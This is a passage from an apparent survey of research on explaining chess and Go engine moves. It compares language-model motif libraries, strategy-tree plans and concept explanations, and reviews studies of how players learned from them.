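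Another group could study the same positions with the examples for each concept grouped together, or with a short description such as the one about quiet moves and long-term sacrifices. If these players improved more than those who saw only the positions and lines, the grouping or the description would have helped. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. A grandmaster who had seen only the line for Qc1 but preferred Rxh5 could then find out what is wrong with Rxh5.

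## Testing whether stated concepts hold in unseen positions

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions never got a description of the concept behind them. When someone does put a concept into words, others can check it, because the feature should appear on good boards and be missing from bad ones. If this holds only for the boards the concept was drawn from, the explanation is no more useful to a listener than the lines of play. Press and Golubev ran this check on explanations by eight language models.

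### Spoiling a good line

The test used 100 positions from different master games. In each, the engine Stockfish 18 rates exactly one move as keeping a modest advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, and the foil is a move at least 75 centipawns worse. The positions were chosen by these ratings, not by how surprising the best move was, so some of the 100 moves may be ones any master would play.

The test then runs as follows.

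1. Stockfish plays both sides after the best move, and separately after the foil, until it reaches a quiet board, on which neither king is in check and no piece is about to fall. (In the middle of an exchange, a count of material would mislead.)
2. From each quiet board, the researchers follow several plausible continuations. They keep 12 quiet boards that come from the best move and preserve the advantage, called positives, and 12 that come from the foil, called negatives.
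3. They also make eight "nearby negatives", which follow the good line until the player who is ahead throws the advantage away with a weaker move.
4. A language model sees four positives and four negatives. It proposes motifs, each written as a Python function that returns True or False for any board.
5. The researchers run each function on the remaining eight positives and eight negatives, and on all eight nearby negatives, which the model never sees.

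A motif should be true on positives and false on both kinds of negative. Its generalisation score is the lowest of the three accuracies. A motif that is true on 7 of 8 positives, false on all 8 negatives and false on only 1 of 8 nearby negatives has accuracies of 0.875, 1 and 0.125, so it scores 0.125. The average, 0.67, would hide that the motif is usually still there after the advantage has gone.

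Code leaves little room for vagueness, since a phrase such as "active pieces" has to be written as a count of something. But the score applies to the code, not to the explanation that a reader sees. Another language model writes that explanation after the motif has run and adds facts about the board.

### A library of motifs

Press and Golubev compare two ways of getting motifs. In direct prompting, the model looks at the eight boards and proposes three motifs for that position. In their method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), the model builds a library of motifs beforehand and then picks up to three from it.

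To build the library, the model proposes one motif in each of 100 rounds. A program runs each motif on the same 200,000 favourable and unfavourable positions that gave the earlier figures for a lead in material. It computes the motif's gap, the Δ in the ranking formula, and rejects any motif with a gap of 0.01 or less. The model receives the result, sometimes with boards on which the motif failed, before making its next proposal.

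The library also has a rule against near-duplicates. For each new motif, the program takes the favourable positions in which it is true and calculates the share in which an existing motif is also true. If the share is above 70%, the new motif is added only if it has the larger gap, and it then replaces the old one. One proposed motif described certain favourable imbalances of pieces and was true in 10,870 of the favourable positions. The player to move was ahead in material in all of them, and the motif's gap of 0.097 was much smaller than that of a lead in material, so the program rejected it. The rule can also make results worse, as in one run where a motif about a centralised queen replaced an older motif with a smaller gap and the score on the test positions fell from 0.191 to 0.175.

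To explain a particular move, BinProp keeps the motifs that fit at least half of the positives and half of the negatives shown. It then ranks them by gap times fit, which heavily favours general motifs. A lead in material has a gap of 0.56, so it scores 0.28 even with a fit of 0.5. A more specific motif with a gap of 0.05 scores only 0.05 even when it fits every board perfectly. The listener would therefore hear about material first, although the specific motif describes this position better.

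The ranking doesn't seem to improve scores. Press and Golubev tried other ways of choosing from the same libraries for four of the models, and picking at random among the motifs that fit did about as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, scored 0.214 with the ranking and 0.221 with random choice. Checking the fit matters far more. When they chose by gap alone, without that check, the score for Qwen3.5 fell from 0.178 to 0.016.

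### The scores

| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
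| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |

In chess, the average score rises from 0.079 with direct prompting to 0.235 with BinProp. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, goes from the lowest score to the highest. The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero for all eight models except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose gain is small enough to be chance.

Direct prompting does badly because most of its motifs are what Press and Golubev call brittle, meaning that they fit the boards shown through some detail that has little to do with the advantage. For one position, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. For others, GPT-5.5 proposed that White's bishops are on c1 and g2, and Opus 5 proposed that each side has a queen and at least one rook. All three motifs were true on every nearby negative, so they scored zero. The models had been asked for general chess concepts and occasionally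 found one, such as a GPT-5.5 motif in which an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's king, which scored 0.875.

The same thing happened in Go. One of Qwen3.5's motifs required three black stones on a fixed stretch of the board. The BinProp libraries contain ideas that a Go player would recognise. One in Kimi-K3's library estimates territory from nearby stones, and one in GPT-5.6 Sol's compares how many stones each side has in groups close to capture. BinProp also raised the average in shogi (Japanese chess) and draughts, though Fable 5 fell from 0.355 to 0.241 in draughts.

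Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to move 37. They list three motifs that hold eight half-moves after P10 but not after E12, G4 or D12, KataGo's three best alternatives. This is weak evidence, because Opus 5's Go library has 35 motifs, and if each were true or false at random, about two would be true on the first of four boards and false on the other three. The alternatives also don't include P7, the move Redmond expected, so the motifs don't explain why P10 was played instead of P7.

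### Eight boards against 200,000

BinProp had much more evidence to draw on than direct prompting did. Every motif in a library had passed a check on 200,000 positions with engine evaluations, whereas a directly prompted model had only eight boards and could not test whether its idea fit them by accident. A fairer comparison would let the model propose motifs for the position it is given and then run them through the same large check, which the queen on d1 motif would probably fail.

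Shorter runs give some idea of which parts of BinProp help. In one set, the models proposed each motif without seeing earlier proposals or results, though the motifs still had to pass the program's checks. Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did better this way than with the full loop (0.160 against 0.105 for Fable 5), while GLM-5.2 did worse, so the feedback doesn't reliably help. In all these runs, the model wrote its motifs for chess in general and a program tested them on many games.

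A defender of the concept-based account would predict roughly this. A feature that has already worked in thousands of other games tends to work in a new one too, unlike a feature drawn from a single position, which tends to be an accident of that position. BinProp's motifs transfer between games in this sense, because the models wrote them from Lichess games and the test positions came from a separate collection of master games.

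But the motifs that transfer best are often not compact. One of Fable 5's motifs requires that the player to move isn't behind in material, isn't in check, and has no piece that the opponent can profitably capture. The player must also have at least one of six advantages: a winning capture, a weak enemy pawn under siege, a queen or rook inside the enemy position, a safe advanced pawn, a trapped enemy piece, or a strong attack on the king. A player told only that this motif is present would know that something is going well, but not what. The motif is closer to a small evaluation function than to a unit of knowledge in Schut and colleagues' sense. When another language model sorted the motifs by theme, 76% of those in the two best chess libraries combined at least two chess ideas, compared with 32% in the two worst.

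### What a coin would score

In chess and in Go, no model with either method reached 0.35, the approximate average score for random guessing. A function that returned True or False at random for each board would get about half of each group right, but the lowest of three such results is usually below a half. With eight boards in each group, it averages about 0.35.

An average of 0.3 doesn't mean that the motifs are worse than useless. Boards from the same line resemble one another, so a real feature tends to be present on nearly all the boards in a group or on hardly any. A motif that persists on the nearby negatives therefore gets 0, while a coin flip would get 3 or 4 of the 8 right. The average could come from motifs that work almost perfectly in a third of the positions and fail completely in the rest, or from motifs that are mediocre everywhere, and the difference would matter a good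 deal to a listener.

A method can therefore raise this score by producing motifs that appear and disappear between similar boards, whether or not they track the advantage. Motifs with many alternatives might well do that. Selecting motifs with hindsight also inflates the score. Press and Golubev report that choosing the best motif for each position across all eight models, knowing the answers, would raise BinProp's score to 0.660, and they suggest that better selection could improve results. By comparison, the best of 24 random functions would average about 0.60.

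In another experiment, they drew many sets of ten motifs from the four best libraries and built a simple position evaluator from each set, with one weight per motif. Each evaluator then compared boards reached through Stockfish's best move with boards reached through a weaker one. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalisation scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Random functions could not have produced this result, so the score does reflect something about chess. The evidence is not very independent, however, because both measures depend on telling the continuations of a good move from those of a weaker one.

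### Fifteen masters

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, to pick the better of two explanations of why one position was better than another for White or Black. The same model produced both explanations, one through direct prompting and one through BinProp, and the players didn't know which was which. They preferred the BinProp explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split.

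The players didn't agree with one another much either. When two of them judged the same question, they made the same choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the questions where everyone agreed, 74.6% of choices went to BinProp, but those questions had only 71 choices in total, and the interval runs from 48.4% to 94.7%.

Players chose the explanation with the higher generalisation score slightly more often than they chose the BinProp explanation. Thirteen of the 15 players chose the higher-scoring explanation more often than not, and it won 60.8% of choices overall. This is modest evidence that experts like explanations that generalise. It is less clear what the players were reacting to, because they read the finished text, which included added facts about the board, while the score was based on the underlying code.

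### Commentary can be true and still not travel

Press and Golubev's main comparison is with the method in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), which uses concepts to guide written commentary on chess moves. Kim and colleagues start from concepts that an older version of Stockfish can score, such as king safety. For each concept, they take 10,000 positions with very high scores and 10,000 with very low scores, and find the direction that best separates the two groups in the activations of Leela Chess Zero, an open engine similar to AlphaZero. This direction is a concept vector for an idea people already have, whereas Schut and colleagues looked for ideas people lack. To comment on a move, the method measures each concept before and after the move and has a language model write about those that changed most.

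Five club players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the guided comments scored 0.60 for correctness, compared with 0.36 for comments from the same language model, GPT-4o, without guidance and 0.62 for comments people had posted on a chess forum. The guided comments also got the highest ratings for relevance. The guidance reduced references to illegal moves and missing pieces from 46% of comments to 20%, but mistakes about long-term advantages stayed at 28%.

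On the generalisation test, the method scored 0.051 with Fable 5 as its writer, compared with 0.031 for direct prompting and 0.296 for BinProp. Written plans made from a strategy tree, using a method based on that of Cui and colleagues, scored 0.024 to 0.028. In a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov, the guided commentary on a knight move to e4 pointed to the centralised knight, but the knight may well stay there after White has thrown the advantage away.

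The comparison puts commentary at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues measure what changes as soon as the move is played, while the test uses boards from several moves later. Fable 5 also had to turn each comment into Python functions, and a comment scored zero if no function both worked and passed two checks that it preserved the comment's meaning. People write commentary to describe a particular moment in a game, and a comment can do that well without containing a reusable rule.

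Fact-checking can't replace the generalisation test, though, because the brittle motif that scored zero, "White's bishops are on c1 and g2", would pass a fact-check every time. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split commentary into single claims and checked them with engine-supported tools and expert annotations. Without tools, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong. Access to tools made the commentary much more accurate, but it still covered only a limited share of the ideas that experts had noted.

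### Recognising a good result is not finding a move

All 24 test boards for a motif come from the same starting position, and nobody has to choose a move. So even a high score doesn't show that a player could use the motif to decide where to play such a move next, which is what Biddulph wanted from an explanation of move 37.

On the dispute between the two accounts, the study supports the limited conclusion that words can identify good results in games they didn't come from, at least when a program has filtered them on a large number of positions. Language models mostly fail to infer such a concept from a few boards. An outcome-based theorist can accept both findings, because the motifs describe where a move leads.

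Changing the starting position can make a concept harder to detect even when the concept stays the same. In the chess network study described in the previous section, Lomasov and colleagues trained detectors for six human concepts on standard chess, then tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, with knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) dropping from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Yet detectors trained on Chess960 itself reached only 72.5% for outposts. Those detectors had few positions to learn from, but Chess960 positions may also be harder, in which case the concept may have transferred about as well as it could.

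An older experiment comes closer to testing where to play a move. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, wrote seven tactical ideas as logical rules, among them the fork, the pin and the skewer. Each rule checks whether it applies to a position and, if it does, suggests up to three moves. They ran the rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games and measured two things. Coverage is the share of positions to which a rule applies. Divergence measures how much worse its suggestions are than the engine's best move. For a position in which the rule suggests moves 1 to n, it is

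error₁ / log₂ 2 + error₂ / log₂ 3 + … + errorₙ / log₂ (n + 1),

where each error is the difference between the engine's evaluation of its own best move and of the suggested one. They average this over the positions to which the rule applies.

The rule for forks applied to 32% of positions and had a divergence of 676, compared with 328 for a rule that picked a random legal move. With Stockfish as the judge, all seven tactics did worse than random. One likely reason is that the rules are too loose. Krishnan and Martens's definition of a fork requires the moved piece to attack the king and another piece, but not to be safe from capture, so a player who forked whenever the rule allowed it would often lose the forking piece.

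However, the comparison with random moves is probably unfair, because the formula adds up errors without dividing by the number of suggestions, and the random rule seems to have suggested only one move. Three suggestions, each as bad as a random move, would give 328 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or about 699. Compared with that figure, forks are slightly better than random, and skewers, at 748, are slightly worse.

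In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) had a program learn such rules from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested them on 100 other positions. The rules matched the beginners' moves better than random moves did. Because the test measured agreement with beginners, a rule could succeed by capturing a common bad habit.

### A test on new starting positions

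A test that could count against the concept-based account would draw on all of these. The explainer would see one surprising move and its continuations, and would have to state a rule that names a cue visible before the move and the kind of move to make when that cue is present. The examiner would then apply the rule to positions from other games before anyone had looked at a continuation. An engine could judge each suggested move, for example by checking whether it comes within 50 centipawns of the best one.

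Half of the positions should be look-alikes in which the move fails. Changing a single detail can produce one, such as moving Black's h-pawn from h7 to h6 so that the queen sacrifice on b7 no longer works. Suppose a rule drawn from that sacrifice names the right move in 45 of 50 positions that call for it, but also recommends the sacrifice in 30 of 50 look-alikes. The rule is right in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, and taking the lower figure, as Press and Golubev do, gives a score of 0.4. It probably omits the king's lack of an escape square. Choosing moves at random would score badly on this test, because a chess position usually offers dozens of legal moves and few are good.

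Deciding which new positions call for the concept is harder. For a familiar idea, the examiner can use puzzles that people have already labelled, but no such labels exist for an idea that only a machine has had. The examiner could select positions using Schut and colleagues' vectors, but the test would then assume that the vector is the right concept. Alternatively, the examiner could collect positions in which the engine's best move is one that a model of human play would hardly ever choose. (Krishnan and Martens used such a model, Maia, as their weaker judge.) Any one rule would cover only a few of these positions, so its coverage would mean little by itself, but the examiner could compare it with the coverage of rules drawn from other moves.

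The test also needs a control group that sees the same continuations but gets no rule. The outcome-based account holds that the continuations fully explain why the move was good. If the control group found fewer of the right moves in new positions than the group given the rule, the rule would have provided something that the continuations did not.

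## Which explanations help people and models play better

Testing whether an explanation helps players choose a move requires giving it to them and seeing what they do next. Cui and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, giving some players the engine's continuations and others only the names of the concepts behind those continuations. The continuations helped much more. Whether this counts against the concept-based account depends on what the players had to do and how much of a concept its name conveys.

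### A hundred puzzles

The 100 puzzles came from Lichess, whose players vote on each puzzle's themes. These themes served as the concept keywords. For the continuations, Cui and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to build a strategy tree for each puzzle, covering the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn. Two OpenAI language models from 2025, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, solved the puzzles. They also wrote plans, short prose descriptions of what to do, from the tree, the keywords or both.

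The test follows whichever of three replies the player handles worst. When the puzzle ends, Stockfish evaluates the board, and the Lichess formula converts its evaluation of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

A level position scores 0.5, and an advantage of 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight, scores 0.75. The averages below are for plans that o3 wrote.

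| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A plan written from the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A plan written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| A plan written from both | 0.793 | 0.509 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| (Stockfish playing for itself) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Keywords made no clear difference to o3, whose score was 0.011 lower with them, well within the variation between runs. They raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.195 to 0.320. Without help, gpt-oss-120b typically lost positions that Stockfish would have won, so it had far more room to improve, and a hint about the kind of move to look for may have prevented some of its worst blunders.

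The tree brought o3 almost to Stockfish's level, and a plan written from the tree closed about three-quarters of the gap. Adding keywords to the tree did not improve o3's plans for either player. Cui and colleagues noticed that the models tended to append the concepts to the list of moves instead of using them to shorten it.

The 0.475 that gpt-oss-120b scored with plans o3 wrote from keywords probably doesn't show that concepts helped. Cui and colleagues read the plans and found that o3 had included some moves it worked out itself. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the plans from keywords, o3 scored only 0.519 with them, worse than it did unaided.

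In one puzzle, White's rook on d6 is giving check to Black's king on d7, and the solution begins with the king taking the rook. Given only keywords, both models suggested an illegal capture with the queen. Both gave the right move when they were given the tree, but they called the rook a knight. This mistake doesn't matter to a player who only needs the move, but it would lead someone who wants to know why Black is winning to miscount the material.

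Cui and colleagues also had each model criticise and revise its own plans over three rounds. When o3 revised its plans written from the tree, scores rose to 0.851 with o3 as the player and 0.654 with gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss-120b revised its plans, both players' scores fell. Its revised plan for the puzzle above recommended the right capture but then advised Black to accept that the game was essentially lost.

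### The tree contains the answers

The test draws the opponent's replies from Stockfish's top three, the same ones the tree covers, so a player who copied moves from the tree could score 0.877. The 0.851 therefore mostly measures how well o3 can look up and follow instructions. This is useful to know because some listeners need only instructions, like the player in the back-rank example who had a single reply to find. But it doesn't show that the tree helped o3 better understand why the moves were good.

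There is some evidence that o3 didn't simply copy. Cui and colleagues repeated the test on 50 positions from xiangqi (Chinese chess), a game with far less English-language material for a model to learn from. o3 scored 0.083 unaided, 0.388 with a plan and 0.453 with the tree, while the engine scored 0.651. Copying would have brought o3 close to the engine's score. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 treated the tree as a hint and still relied on its own ability to play.

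One clear advantage of plans over trees is that they are shorter. For a puzzle of three single moves (solver, opponent, solver), a tree that covers k replies at each opponent turn contains 1 + 2k moves. With two more single moves, it contains 1 + 2k + 2k². Going from one reply to five therefore lengthens the tree from 3 moves to 11 for the shorter puzzle and from 5 to 61 for the longer one. For one three-move puzzle, o3's plan only about doubled in length over the same range. With six replies, some trees exceeded the amount of text o3 can read at once.

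Players did about as well with plans as with trees at most sizes. A plan can be shorter because the writer found an idea that covers several replies or left some replies out. Cui and colleagues saw o3 cut less important narration as the tree grew, and in longer puzzles the models sometimes omitted whole branches. But o3 also ended some plans with a sentence such as "in every branch you're a rook to the good", which covers all the replies.

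### Thirty students

To test people, Cui and colleagues recruited 30 university students, 25 of whom had chess.com ratings, none above 2000. Each student worked through 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. They had no help with ten puzzles, saw the book's solution for another ten, and for the remaining ten saw a plan that o3 had written from the tree. The kind of help given for each puzzle varied between students, so that easy puzzles would not favour one kind.

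| Students received | Main line only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| The book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| A plan by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| (Stockfish playing for itself) | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped. The students did slightly better with o3's plans on the main line, but slightly better with the book's descriptions when the opponent could choose among three replies. o3 itself played better with its own plans in both tests, and matched Stockfish on the main line. So if the students' small advantage with the book is real, anyone who used o3 to judge which descriptions are best for people would have picked the wrong ones in the second test.

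The difference of 0.018 may be noise, since the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12 and Cui and colleagues report no significance test. The gain of 0.094 from the book's solutions over no description is more reliable. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the test stopped and evaluated the board as soon as a student left Stockfish's line.

The book's solutions name a concept and also show the outcome. In one puzzle, White's queen takes a knight on d5, where Black's queen can recapture. The book gives this short line and adds that White regains the queen with a knight fork. o3's plan instead lists answers to three replies, and it mistakenly calls the captured knight a pawn. A student with the book had to work out the other two replies alone. Yet students' scores fell less between the main line and the worst reply with the book (0.042) than with o3's plans (0.091). This is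 consistent with an idea helping against replies that nobody has described, although the book's texts also differ from o3's in length and accuracy.

### A name is not a lesson

Proponents of the concept-based account can reject the keyword scores as evidence against it. They want an explanation to identify a feature that marks which situations call for a move, and a keyword only names a theme. In the noughts-and-crosses example, the words "double threat" alone would not tell O which square to avoid. The players in Cui and colleagues' experiment received no definition of the concepts, no examples from other games and no cue to look for. They also never moved on to a new puzzle, where a concept is supposed to be most useful.

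Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) came closer to teaching a concept in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They recruited chess players online for up to ten practice puzzles and five unaided test puzzles, all based on a fork or a pin. After a mistake in practice, every player saw the recommended move. One group saw only the move, a second also read an uninformative explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also read how the tactic worked on that board, for example that the pawn forks the king and rook.

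They scored each attempt as

1 / √(moves × seconds).

The group that read about the tactic had an average test score of 0.129, compared with 0.110 for the group with no explanation and 0.102 for the group with empty explanations. Someone who found the two right moves in 30 seconds would score 0.129, as would someone who needed three tries but only 20 seconds. Naming the tactic was significantly better than giving an empty explanation, but not significantly better than giving none.

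The study is therefore weak evidence that a named concept carries over to new puzzles. Every group had already seen an introduction to forks and pins, which would have reduced the advantage of explaining them again. Shymanski and colleagues also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the players had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. If explanations affected who gave up, discarding these attempts could have changed the comparison.

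In their survey, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the explanations explained. The group with empty explanations had even scored highest during practice, at 0.130. People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it will help them later, which is a reason to give less weight to the preference studies in earlier sections.

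### Connect 4 and a moon landing

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, found a larger benefit from concepts in Connect 4, a simpler game in which players drop counters into columns and try to get four in a row. They required a concept to be grounded in human knowledge of the game, relate to the goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" would qualify but "knight on a4" would not. Their concepts for Connect 4 included controlling the centre, making three in a row and blocking a win.

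Seventy-five people were divided into five groups. Everyone played three scored games, watched an expert program, and then played three more games. One group got no explanation of the program's moves, one heard only which column it would choose, and one also heard the numerical value of each choice. The other two groups heard the concepts behind the choice, for example that column 4 controls the centre and makes three in a row. One of these received concepts that a trained model had matched to the moves, and the other received the correct ones. The group with the model's concepts improved significantly more than the groups with no explanation, the move alone or the values. It did about as well as the group with the correct concepts, even though the model picked the wrong explanation about 14% of the time.

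So beginners can learn more from concepts than from numbers. But the study doesn't compare concepts with lines of play, because nobody in it saw a continuation. The scoring also probably favoured concepts, because a player's score was the average reward per move, and for Connect 4 the researchers had built the reward from the same concepts. Someone who had just heard about controlling the centre could score more by playing there, whether or not they won more games.

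The second game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. Ordinary concept explanations did not help the 105 participants, who were split into seven groups. The explanations appeared at almost every instant and gave up to four reasons at once, such as that firing the left engine moves the craft towards the centre, slows it, reduces its tilt and saves fuel. Participants improved significantly only when Das and colleagues both removed the less urgent reasons and merged repeated advice, for example into a suggestion to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. This supports the requirement that a concept should leave out irrelevant information, since a list of true and reusable concepts can be as hard to use as a long line of moves.

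### What a move makes possible

Explanations of outcomes can also carry over to new situations. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment with programs that play scenarios built in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. The researchers first collected 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched such a program. These often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. For example, building a barracks allows the program to train soldiers. The researchers therefore compared causal explanations with distal ones. A causal explanation of training a soldier gave the goal it served, such as destroying more enemy units. A distal explanation added that training the soldier would enable an attack, and gave the target number of soldiers.

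Ninety people each worked through three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal ones. They then watched new situations and chose what the program would do next or, in the collaborative scenario, what they should do to help it. The table shows how often they were right.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
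| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but beat causal explanations significantly only in the collaborative one. The task there was to build a series of structures, each of which made the next possible, so knowing what a step enables comes close to knowing what to do. The programs also had only four or five actions to choose from. In such a game, the same action repeatedly has the same consequence, and a person who has heard it once can reuse it. A chess move has no such fixed consequence, since the same knight move may win a queen in one game and lose the knight in another.

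### Professionals after AlphaGo

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most. Go provides evidence over several years, because professionals could watch AlphaGo's moves from March 2016 but could not inspect a comparable engine's analysis until October 2017, when the open-source Leela Zero was released. For any position, Leela Zero showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation.

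Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used those dates to separate learning from moves and learning from analysis. They took about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, played between January 2014 and March 2020, and had Leela Zero choose its own move in each position. They then measured

gap = winning chance after the engine's move − winning chance after the player's move,

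with Leela Zero estimating both chances. If the engine's move led to a 52% chance and the player's to 48.5%, the gap would be 3.5 percentage points, which is about the average in the data.

The gap hardly changed during the 19 months in which professionals had only AlphaGo's moves, but it fell markedly after Leela Zero's release. By this measure, the rethinking Song Taegon described during the Lee match brought little improvement until players could see an engine's analysis.

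Shin and colleagues also looked at players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little or no access to Go engines for at least six months. Their gap stayed roughly flat while the other players' gap fell. This makes it less likely that the whole profession was improving for some reason unrelated to the engines.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the AI's "reasoning processes". But Leela Zero displayed only candidate moves, numbers and lines of play, with no named concepts. If professionals learned from this display, that is good evidence that people can learn a lot from continuations, as the outcome-based account claims. Professionals may well have drawn concepts from the lines and passed them on to one another, but the data can't show this.

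But the improvement may not have come from the display. The essayist Karlsson points out that open-source software also gave players direct access to a superhuman engine, which let them practise on huge numbers of positions. Someone who can check any position with an engine learns more than someone who has only the games AlphaGo played, even if the engine shows only its moves. The comparison with soldiers doesn't settle this, because the soldiers lacked both the analysis and the practice, and could play in tournaments at most once a month.

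Memorising the engine's openings probably doesn't explain all of the professionals' improvement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports better decisions at moves 21 to 50 as well as at the start of the game, and by that stage Go has too many possible positions for anyone to memorise the best moves. In a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also reports better moves after the release of a Go engine, especially early in the game.

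Shin and colleagues found that players improved only in roughly their first 50 moves, with no clear change from the 51st to the 140th. They suggest that mid-game positions are too complex, and vary too much between matches, for players to find new strategies there. Professionals learned something from the lines that worked in unfamiliar positions, but apparently only while those positions still resembled ones they had studied.

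### Tactical and quiet positions

Whether a line of play is enough probably depends on the kind of position. Cui and colleagues chose puzzles because good and bad play there lead to very different results, and each puzzle ends after a few moves. Press and Golubev tested motifs in positions with only a modest advantage at stake and no forced mate. Each group's explanations did well on the task it had designed them for. Written plans did badly on Press and Golubev's test, and nobody has tried the motifs on Cui and colleagues' puzzles.

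A strategy tree should be less useful in a quiet position, because play soon leaves the tree. Suppose a human opponent chooses one of the tree's three replies 70% of the time. In a puzzle with one opposing reply, the tree covers the solver's last move in 70% of games. After six replies, play is still in the tree in only about 12% of games (0.7⁶). Once play leaves the tree, the player has to rely on what he understood about the position.

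In tactical play, both language models and students did better when they were given concrete continuations for the position they faced. Naming the concepts added little, except for a weak player.

The evidence on longer-term learning is more mixed. Go professionals improved when they could study an engine's lines, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions improved with lines and no labels. But beginners in Connect 4 learned more from concepts than from numbers, and online chess players may have learned a little from hearing the name of a tactic. This may be because experts can extract the idea from a line themselves while beginners need someone to point it out, but no study here gave both groups the same explanations.

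We have the least evidence about quiet play. The Go result is probably relevant, since many early moves in Go don't force a reply, and so are the grandmasters' scores on moves such as Qc1. But neither study compared stating a concept with showing a continuation.

One experiment could make that comparison in both tactical and quiet positions. Players would see an engine's move, then spend the same length of time studying one of four things: the move alone, a strategy tree, a taught concept, or the tree and the concept together. Players taught the concept would get a definition, a cue visible before the move, and two examples from other games. Each player would then continue from the position against opponents who could play moves outside the tree. A week later, the players would look for moves in new positions, including some that look similar but call for a different approach.

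In the quiet positions, the players would have to continue for many moves, since the benefit of a quiet move may take that long to appear. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a suitable setup. Its participants saw the board after a recommended move and played out the rest of the game against a program at about their own level, with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move. The researchers chose positions in which their simulations predicted that another method's move would help these players more than Stockfish's. The best move for an engine may be a poor one for a person who doesn't know how to follow it up, and an explanation might help that person do so.

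The experiment would also need many quiet positions. By the Lichess formula, choosing a level continuation over one worth 100 centipawns loses only 9 percentage points, whereas o3's unaided score in the puzzles was about 25 points below Stockfish's. If scores varied as widely as in the puzzles, detecting an effect about a third as large would take about eight times as many positions.

If players did better on the original position with the tree than with the concept, in both tactical and quiet positions, Cui and colleagues' result would hold beyond tactics, and a concept would be of little use to a player concerned with a single game. If the tree's advantage disappeared in quiet positions, concepts would be worth having even for a single game, because they would still help after the opponent played a move outside the tree. If the concept helped only in the new positions a week later, the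 better explanation would depend on what the player had to do next, as in the purpose-based account. Results from the group given both would show whether seeing the line still helps a player who has learned the concept.

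## Whether the explanation must match what the system computed

People disagree over whether an explanation that is true of the move and useful to the player must also match the engine's computation. A student who plays better after hearing the explanation loses nothing if the engine chose its move for some other reason. But the developer in the back-rank example could miss a bug, because the line ending in checkmate would show why the move was good even if the bug had kept the engine from reaching that line.

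Researchers who write motifs and plans mostly leave the engine out of their tests. Press and Golubev check a motif against boards, and Cui and colleagues check a plan by how well somebody plays with it, so neither score depends on which program picked the move. Such tests may be enough for explaining an engine's play as a whole. Training keeps whatever helps a program win, so what makes a move good is plausibly part of why a strong engine plays it. This argument is weaker for a single move, because training rewards results however the program gets them, and the program may have found the move through a habit that works in most positions.

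Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the steps of a neural network's internal computation, also require explanations to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed when it chose the move.

### True of the board

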